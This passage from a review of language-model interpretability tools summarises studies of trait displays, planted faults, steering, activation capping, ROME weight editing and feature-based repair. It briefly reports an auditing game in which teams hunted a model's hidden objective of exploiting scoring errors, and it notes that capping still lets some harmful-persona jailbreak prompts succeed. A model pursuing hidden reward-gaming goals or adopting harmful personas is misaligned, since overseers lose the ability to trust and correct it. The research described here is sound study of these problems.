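If v were (3, 4) and a were (6, 3), the score would be (18 + 12) ÷ 25, or 1.2. The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 so that users can compare traits. It can show the scores before Llama starts its reply.

Each participant had two ten-minute chats, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot that was willing to play any character. They read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits before each chat, then rated its behaviour afterwards. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to no display, a fixed chart based on the instructions alone, or a display that updated after every message. They measured each person's error over the six traits:

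error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

In the first chat, the average error was 0.57 for predictions about the assistant and 0.63 for predictions about the role-playing chatbot. After ten minutes of conversation, the average error in people's ratings was slightly higher, at 0.64 and 0.69, when measured against the average scores for the whole chat.

In the second chat, people with either display had modestly smaller errors than people without one (by 0.36 standard deviations). If the errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. Most of the benefit was in chats with the role-playing chatbot.

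It is less clear that these people understood the chatbot better, because the study compared their ratings with the same scores that the display showed them. Seeing the scores could bring people's ratings closer to them even if the scores were wrong. Karny and colleagues point out that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't simply copy one reading, which makes the task harder but doesn't show that the scores were correct.

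The researchers checked the scores and found that they closely followed the level of each trait specified in written instructions. Three people also confirmed that the instructions expressed roughly the intended levels. Neither check compared the scores with independent judgments of the replies in real conversations.

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the display, and judged from the replies that the chatbot was "very kind and empathetic". The participant rated its empathy at the maximum of 1, while the average score was −0.38. That disagreement alone produces an error of at least 0.56, which the study counts as the participant's mistake. But the replies seemed supportive, so the average score may have been wrong.

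The other participant had the fixed chart, which showed the assistant as very mildly empathetic. After a question about retirement savings, the empathy score, which this participant couldn't see, fell to −0.65 and stayed low. The participant found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring", so their impression of the text agreed with the score.

A score could detect a tendency that the text conceals, such as flattering the user, which is partly why the researchers measured activations. To show that it does, they would need to show that the scores predict something outside the display. They could check the scores against ratings of the replies by people who had never seen the scores, or test whether people guess what the chatbot will say next better with the display than without it.

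The study also asked people how well they thought they could predict an AI's behaviour. Those who never saw a display became more confident by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but no more accurate. Confidence did not increase among those who saw one. This suggests that a display can curb overconfidence, although the rise in the group without one was barely significant (p = 0.046).

### Finding a planted fault

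Researchers can set a firmer standard by planting a fault, because they then know the right answer. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists can overlook such a fault even when a chart shows it clearly. The researchers trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced their age with 38, the average, as careless handling of missing data might do. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, which appeared as a spike in the charts.

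Eleven data scientists explored the model with one of two popular tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers asked a question about each of six problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The data may be too old for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
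| Missing ages appear as 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs both record education | 3 of 11 |
| The categories for working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer has three names | 1 of 11 |

The problems that most people noticed are ones an experienced data scientist might raise without any chart. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and used the chart to justify the fault, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Since everyone had a tool, the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer of the problems without one.

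Users often don't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models they had trained to rely on planted spurious cues. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background rather than a distinct object. Methods that highlight parts of the input could also make a model seem to rely on a spurious cue when it didn't.

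Those methods mostly explain one prediction at a time. The closest test of newer language-model tools is the auditing game that Anthropic later gave to AI agents. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the original version, in which four teams of people investigated the model that had learned to exploit errors in its scoring. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered its objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed.

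The winning teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The result is good evidence that a skilled team with deep access can find a hidden objective. But the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much the SAEs added. A team could also find the invented documents about scoring errors with a text search of the training data, without looking at any SAE features. A better test of SAEs would give every team the data and the weights, but give only some teams the SAE.

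### Trusting a model to the right degree

Questionnaires about trust usually treat more trust as better. Suppose that a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and that users can accept or reject each answer. Here are invented results for two tools:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| Tool A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 |
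| Tool B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

Tool A's users accept 95% of the model's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, so the tool hasn't helped them tell the two apart. They make more correct decisions than people without a tool only because the model is usually right. They also accept more answers than Tool B's users, so Tool A might well rank first for trust on a questionnaire.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) measured both kinds of decision in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added the results. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model appeared to use two facts (floor area and number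 of bathrooms) or eight. Every group saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, and people generally did better by following the model. The last two were odd. One, for example, had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. A model of this kind adds the same amount to the price for a third bathroom whatever the apartment's size, so its predictions were much too high.

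In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. On the odd apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, gave similar results.

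These people saw a complete and exactly true explanation, so errors in it can't be the cause. The researchers suspect that the extra detail kept people from noticing how odd the apartments were. If so, a display of neurons could be worse, since it contains far more detail and some of its labels are wrong. But judging a price from a table is very different from investigating a language model, so the effect may not be the same size.

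Kaur and colleagues instead tested false explanations. In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were rightly less confident than those with correct charts that the model was reasonable, but few said that anything looked suspicious. The two groups considered the model equally ready for use, and about two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment.

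Many respondents may not have understood the charts well enough to question them. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in the charts for individual predictions, and more than half misunderstood the scores completely. Respondents with more machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

### Which interface choices have evidence behind them?

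The last two apartment experiments point to ways of preventing the harm from too much detail. In the third, people estimated each price themselves before they saw the model, then revised their estimate. Seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people, chosen at random, a message that an apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights did harm only among people who didn't get the message.

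The evidence for the warning is stronger, because the researchers varied it within one experiment, whereas the third experiment also changed how they measured reliance on the model. Either idea would be easy to add to a tool like Monitor. It could prompt users to write down a suspected cause before showing any clusters, or warn them when a neuron's activation is far below its activations in the exemplars. Both would need testing there, since a warning helps only if the software can detect what is unusual.

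Some evidence also favours showing users less. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalysed their first two experiments, the people who were shown the most about the model, all eight weights, were the worst at guessing its predictions, and their own price estimates were less accurate. A tool that lists hundreds of clusters may have the same problem.

The form of a chart matters too. The survey by Kaur and colleagues compared charts from two tools. One tool showed a separate curve for each input of a model that adds the curves up. The other used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complicated model. People read the first tool's charts more accurately and with less mental effort. The tools explained different models, which may explain part of the difference, but the two models were almost equally accurate.

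For chatbots, the evidence slightly favours an updating display over a fixed one. In the 2026 study by Karny and colleagues, people with the updating display rated the chatbot's average behaviour more accurately, measured against the display's own scores (p = 0.037). Their ratings were no more accurate when compared with the scores at the start or end of the chat. One user of the fixed chart predicted that the assistant would be mildly sycophantic and gave it almost the same rating afterwards, although the scores had indicated honesty on most turns. A fixed chart may encourage people to stick with their first impression.

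The updating display combined a chart, a graph of each trait over time and several visual cues, such as a pulsing border around the message that caused the largest change. The researchers tested these features only together, so any one of them might be useless or distracting. People found the updating version more innovative and the fixed one clearer. The colours also reflect judgment. The chart marks "romantic" in red, as potentially harmful, but someone who chose a romantic role-play may disagree.

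Some tools rely entirely on their designers' judgment. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool in which a radiologist draws around a suspicious region of a mammogram. The software then uses Jaccard similarity, as NeuroCartography does, to find neurons that respond to roughly the same region.

A neuron counts as matching the region if the similarity is above 0.2. The radiologist can look at the images that activate it most and give it a label, which the software uses in later reports. This lets the radiologist label neurons during ordinary work instead of labelling them all first. But because the search covers every neuron in a layer, some may match the region by chance. Even a good match doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on that neuron, so the radiologist could end up trusting a diagnosis more when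 it rests on something else. Lu and Perer report no user study and acknowledge that the system needs much more evaluation.

Two of Monitor's main design choices, grouping neurons into clusters and linking each cluster to its evidence, have also been only partly tested. People can recognise coherent clusters, and they predict a neuron's response better from several photographs than from one, but none of the studies above tests whether links to the evidence lead people to reject a false finding. Researchers could test this directly by planting a cluster with a wrong title and giving all participants the same task, but giving only half of them working links. They would count how many people in each group noticed the error and how many rejected a correct title, since the links might just make people more suspicious of everything.

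## What does an edit inside the network change?

A user who has found a feature and checked its label may want to change the feature. In Monitor, the user can type a concept and switch it off, and other tools put a control beside each feature. The change can be temporary, through steering, or lasting, through weight editing. Either way, the user assumes that the place where a concept shows up is also a good place to intervene.

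### Adding to a feature and clamping it

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the list of numbers at one layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original list at one token, d is the feature's direction with a length of 1, and α is the strength the user chooses. A negative α weakens the concept.

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how this works with an SAE. The software rebuilds x from the feature strengths and records the error. It then sets one strength to α, rebuilds the list again and adds the error back, so the edit doesn't discard whatever the SAE failed to capture. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves:

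x′ = x + (α − f)d

f is the feature's current strength. If a "cats" feature has a strength of 2 and the user clamps it to 10, the software adds 8 times its direction. At a token where the strength is already 10, it adds nothing. Clamping to 0 is the same as ablation.

Both methods change a list that also carries other information the model needs, such as the user's question and the grammar of the sentence so far. Language models typically rescale this list before each layer uses it, so a large addition shrinks the rest. Suppose the list, treated as a vector, has a length of 10, and the feature's direction is at right angles to it. Adding 5 in that direction gives a length of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. After rescaling to 10, the original content keeps 89% of its strength. Adding 20 gives a length of about 22.4, and the original content keeps only 45%.

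Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that takes this cost into account. A language model rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In this invented example, a user asks for a pasta recipe while strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge:

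| Strength | Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | A recipe that mentions the bridge once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| High | A rambling description of the bridge, with some pasta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Extreme | "Bridge bridge bridge" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues found that with every steering method they tried, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also rose and then fell as strength increased.

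### Does steering beat a prompt?

AxBench takes 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in two Gemma models. For each concept, a method has to make the model work the concept into its replies to ten unrelated instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

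| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns a small change to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
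| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and fine-tuning came second. The last two rows matter more to someone using a tool like Monitor. The probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be poor at producing it, which fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that most features they could describe reliably had different meanings on the input and output sides.

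AxBench is a limited test of repair because it only measures adding a concept, whereas someone fixing a fault usually wants to remove one. The SAEs' low scores are also partly due to their labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. If a feature labelled "coffee" really responds to the letters "coff", strengthening it won't produce good sentences about coffee.

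Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it, discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, and kept the 50 best matches whose features also passed a test of their effect on output. They then tuned the strength for each feature on 20 instructions.

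With features from several forums, steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. It still scored below prompting overall, so the subtitle's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest. When judged only on whether the concept appeared, steering scored nearly as well as prompting, so the overall gap comes mostly from damage to the rest of the reply. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

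They suggest that their work also differed from AxBench in tuning the strength for each feature, because they say AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues report choosing AxBench's strength separately for each concept. The choice of features and labels is a more likely cause of the improvement, since 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels again got low scores. The result therefore shows only that some SAE features steer well, while a user usually starts with a particular concept and has to use whatever feature the SAE has for it.

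### Are readable features better controls?

A tool could use description quality to decide which features get a control if features with accurate descriptions also steered better. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model, given descriptions of the SAE's features, could predict which passages activate them. They scored its steering with AxBench's method.

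They compared the SAEs two at a time to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree). The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token (τ = 0.54), and there was no clear link among those with several hundred.

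Wang and colleagues then picked features by what they do to the output. They strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. Keeping only features with large changes roughly doubled the steering scores:

| Model | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
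| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

The improvement is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Still, a quick test of a feature's effect on the output looks like a better guide to steering than the quality of its description.

The paper also reports that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection. But the correlation behind that claim (τ = −0.07) is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection even if their gains were no larger. The weak link among unselected features is the more dependable finding.

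### Limiting a drift instead of pushing

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were already fine, while activation capping intervenes only when the model's activations move too far in one direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual character.

To find the assistant axis, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the model's activations for each role. The axis is the model's average activation in its ordinary character minus the average over the roles it fully played. Steering Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to fully adopt a role. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had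 developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Capping uses this rule:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of numbers at one token, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position along the axis that the software allows. This τ is unrelated to Kendall's τ. Suppose τ is 5. If h is at position 8, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If h is at position 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3v, which raises the position to 5.

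Of the layers and thresholds the researchers tried, the best setting for Qwen capped 8 of its 64 layers and the best for Llama 3.3 70B capped 16 of its 80, both at the 25th percentile of positions in their data. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That is a much better tradeoff than AxBench found for ordinary steering, although the task is different, since the models already have an assistant character to return to. Such prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time without steering, so more than a quarter would still work with capping.

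Neuronpedia has a public demo that shows the default and capped versions of Llama side by side. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced it in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, where they invited users to try to break the capped model and noted that it's "not unbreakable".

The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. English was the only language in which the model's ordinary state lay above the English threshold. In the other 30, capping would alter ordinary replies that showed no drift, especially in languages with little text on the web.

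The direction also varies by language. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored only 0.38. Two separate English runs scored 0.97 against each other. But when Yoo and colleagues steered against the assistant persona in nine languages, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. Recalibrating the threshold therefore seems more urgent than recalibrating the direction. They measured where ordinary states lie but did not run the capped model in other languages, so it is still unclear whether Swahili speakers would notice worse replies.

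### A model built around its controls

In the methods above, researchers look for features in a trained model. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, instead builds the features in during training. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module" that forces every prediction to pass through concepts with readable names. If the module works as intended, users see the concepts the model uses, and changing one should directly change the output.

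The company released its model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, and in June opened a chat platform called Clarity to invited users. Plant and Guo (2026) show how it works in *Introducing Clarity*. The user clicks on a chunk of the model's reply to see which concepts contributed to it and which passages in the training data are most similar to it. A steering button opens a search box where the user can find a concept and amplify or suppress it. A comparison panel then shows the reply with and without the change.

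In Plant and Guo's first example, the model answers a question about African fauna with land animals, and amplifying "Marine Sea Life" adds fish. They acknowledge that a user could often do this by rewording the prompt, and see more value in suppression. In their example of suppression, the model describes a computer scientist as a man. After the user suppresses "Person-Role Nouns", the description is gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

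That conclusion doesn't follow from the example. The concept's name suggests that it covers words for people in roles, so suppressing it may have removed the gendered words but left the association between computing and men. To test this, someone could give the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its ratings before and after the edit. The comparison panel usefully makes such checks easy, but one pair of replies is not enough to rely on.

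Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the same sequence for safety, by finding the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppressing them. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the objection that if training rewards the model for matching its features to labelled concepts, the features might look right without driving its decisions. The examples in Clarity show that some concepts affect the output, but not that the named concepts account for most of it. A direct test would compare Steerling's controls with ordinary prompts on a benchmark such as AxBench.

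### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The same question is more pressing for weight editing, because the change is permanent and the developer must choose which weights to alter. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Kevin Meng, the lead author, later worked on Monitor.

The researchers first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

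1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the software saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back the saved activations at one token and layer.

effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

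A large effect means that the restored activations carry enough information to bring back the answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of those points. One important place was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name ("le" in "Needle"), where the neurons mattered far more than attention.

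ROME treats the weights that follow those neurons as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of the name form a key, k, and the weights W turn it into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the list of numbers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights so that k produces v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

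The table C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and using it keeps the change small for those keys. The whole update is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025).

Here is an invented example with two numbers, in which W returns every key unchanged and C has no effect. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), and the new value should be (3, 1). The difference between the new value and the old is (2, 0). Dividing by kᵀk, which is 2, gives Λ = (1, 0), so the update adds the sum of the key's two numbers to the first number of the output:

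| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1), an unrelated subject | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0), a similar subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The edit doesn't affect the output for a key at right angles to the edited key, but it partly changes the output for a similar key. Editing the model's location for the Space Needle might therefore also change its locations for other towers.

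Meng and colleagues tested for this with CounterFact, a set of false statements to insert into a model. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer, how often it still did when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects:

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | New answer | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
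| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| Editing neurons chosen by attribution | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Editing neurons chosen by attribution hardly worked. Of these methods, it is the closest to an edit button on a neuron's page.

A successful edit still has side effects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. The edit also works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still output "Space Needle" when prompted for a landmark in Seattle.

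### Does knowing the location help?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts and found that ROME worked best at roughly the layers that causal tracing had highlighted. They took this as evidence that facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts where to edit it.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, already knew. Tracing located many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit. For each fact, they ran ROME at several layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, achieved 0.7 of a possible 0.8, or 88%.

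At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages need some care because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with reworded prompts and similar subjects, and with other models and editing methods. They also tried tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when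 the task was to recover the right answer from a noisy subject, which is almost what tracing measures.

Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the information passes in an unedited model, which is not necessarily the best place to change the answer. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

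Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) reply that the location of an edit does matter if one looks for the right thing and tests for more than the new answer. In three newer models, they edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays. An edited model may stop completing the original sentence with "basketball" but still choose it in a multiple-choice question, which suggests that the edit blocked one way of retrieving the fact without removing the fact itself.

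Earlier research had divided this kind of recall into two stages. Some layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the list of numbers at the athlete's name, and later parts of the model extract it to form the answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict the sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They fine-tuned only those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the parts identified by causal tracing, random parts of the same size, or the whole model.

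Editing the parts chosen by causal tracing worked no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes worse, which agrees with Hase. Edits to the lookup layers held up better in multiple-choice questions, and also when the researchers retrained the model on half of the old facts and checked whether the other half came back. So understanding the steps of a computation can improve an edit, at least for simple facts with a known mechanism. But a user can't find these layers in a list of active features. Guo and colleagues had to work them out by hand, with different methods for facts about athletes and for the more varied facts in CounterFact.

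### What should an edit button show?

The experiments above found that knowing where a concept is active does not reliably show where an edit will work. One of the best detectors in AxBench was among the worst methods for steering, and even causal tracing, which does measure causes, didn't predict which layer to edit for a given fact. A tool that displays a feature with an edit button beside it can therefore mislead users, because the button suggests that the feature is the right thing to change when the display shows only where a concept is active.

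The tool should therefore run the edit and show its effects before recommending it. Suppose a user wants to suppress a "Bible verses" feature because a model says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The software could first strengthen and weaken the feature slightly and hide the button if the output barely changes. It could then apply the edit to the following and show the results side by side:

- The original question, reworded in several ways.
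- Similar questions whose answers should stay the same, such as which of two Bible verses comes later.
- Unrelated tasks, to reveal any general damage.

Monitor's edit to the Bible neurons has results only for number comparisons.

As with ablation, the software should compare the edit with the same change to a random feature. It should also try a one-line instruction instead of the edit. If the instruction works equally well, most users should prefer it because they can read and delete it. An edit is more attractive when a later message could override the instruction, as with the personas that capping resists.

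If an edit makes a lasting change to the weights, the tool would also need to check whether the old behaviour returns after further training. Developers often fine-tune a model again after repairing it, and if the edit blocks only one of the ways the model can retrieve a fact, this fine-tuning could bring the old behaviour back without anyone noticing.

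## Do people who inspect a model repair it better?

People who inspect a model can use two kinds of knowledge to repair it. Task knowledge is knowing which information is relevant to the task, for instance that gender has no bearing on whether someone is a surgeon. Network knowledge is knowing which features carry information about gender and what else changes when someone turns them off.

Someone who knows the task can correct the training data without a tool like Monitor. The case for basing repairs on an understanding of the model therefore depends on whether looking inside it leads to better repairs than task knowledge alone.

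### Crowd workers and word clouds

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to repair small text classifiers, a task that required no knowledge of neural networks. Each classifier had 30 features. For each feature, the workers saw a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly.

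Ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, or said that it could be either. The software compared the majority's choice with the class that the feature actually supported in the model, and disabled the feature if they differed. The classifier computes its probabilities as:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of feature activations, W holds the weights that connect features to classes, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies Q and W entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero permanently disconnects that feature. The software then retrained the last layer on the original data.

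A first experiment tested whether people could judge features this way. The researchers ranked the features of restaurant-review classifiers by the workers' ratings and disabled ten at a time. Disabling the ten highest-rated features lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten lowest-rated raised it to 0.743. On a task with four product categories, disabling even the ten lowest-rated features slightly hurt performance.

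The main experiments used classifiers with known weaknesses. For gender bias, the researchers measured the gap in error rates:

gap = |overall rate − rate for men| + |overall rate − rate for women|

If a classifier mistakes 10% of surgeons for nurses overall, but 6% of the men and 18% of the women, the gap is 0.04 + 0.08, or 0.12. These are the results after the workers' votes, averaged over three classifiers per task:

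| Task | Features disabled | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | Gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| | | Gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Abusive or not | 12 | Gap in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| | | Gap in false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Christianity or atheism, tested on new websites | 14.3 | F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews, tested on music reviews | 6 | F1 | 0.695 | 0.701 |

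The religion classifier had learned to recognise atheist newsgroup posts partly by names such as Keith and Gregg, which don't help on other websites. Disabling those features made it slightly worse on the newsgroups (0.853 to 0.828) but clearly better elsewhere. The clothing classifier had fewer flaws to fix. One was that it treated phrases like "my 3 year old" as a sign of a positive review.

The bias against women in the abuse classifier got worse because many features mixed gender with abuse, as in "these girls are terrible". Workers kept these features because they considered the phrases relevant to abuse. They likewise kept features for phrases like "his surgical expertise" in the surgeon task.

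The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word. In the surgeon task, this reduced the gaps to 0.118 and 0.085, with almost the same F1 as the crowd's repair. In the abuse task, it reduced them to 0.205 and 0.184, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743.

The annotator's rule was better than the crowd's judgment, but a program with a list of gendered words could have applied it. The rule does reflect one fact about the network, which is that nobody can turn off "his" alone in a feature that also detects surgical expertise. The crowd workers were asked only about meaning, so they had no reason to consider this.

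The workers' judgments also depended on an accurate display. When the researchers used a different kind of network, disabling the restaurant classifier's middle-ranked features did more damage than disabling its top-ranked ones. The researchers suspect that the word clouds misrepresented those features. If so, the workers understood the task but were judging the features from misleading evidence.

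### When the labels can't reveal the fault

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set a harder problem. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted every label, so the training data gave no indication that the classifier was meant to use profession.

Their repair method, SHIFT, works as follows:

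1. Software estimates which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's answers. It found 67 in Pythia-70M, a small language model.
2. A person reads each feature's exemplars and the tokens it affects, and decides whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers did this themselves and rejected 55.
3. The software sets the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, it retrains the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

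One feature the researchers rejected responded to words about women and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

They tested the repair on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Worst group" is the accuracy for whichever of these four groups the classifier handled worst:

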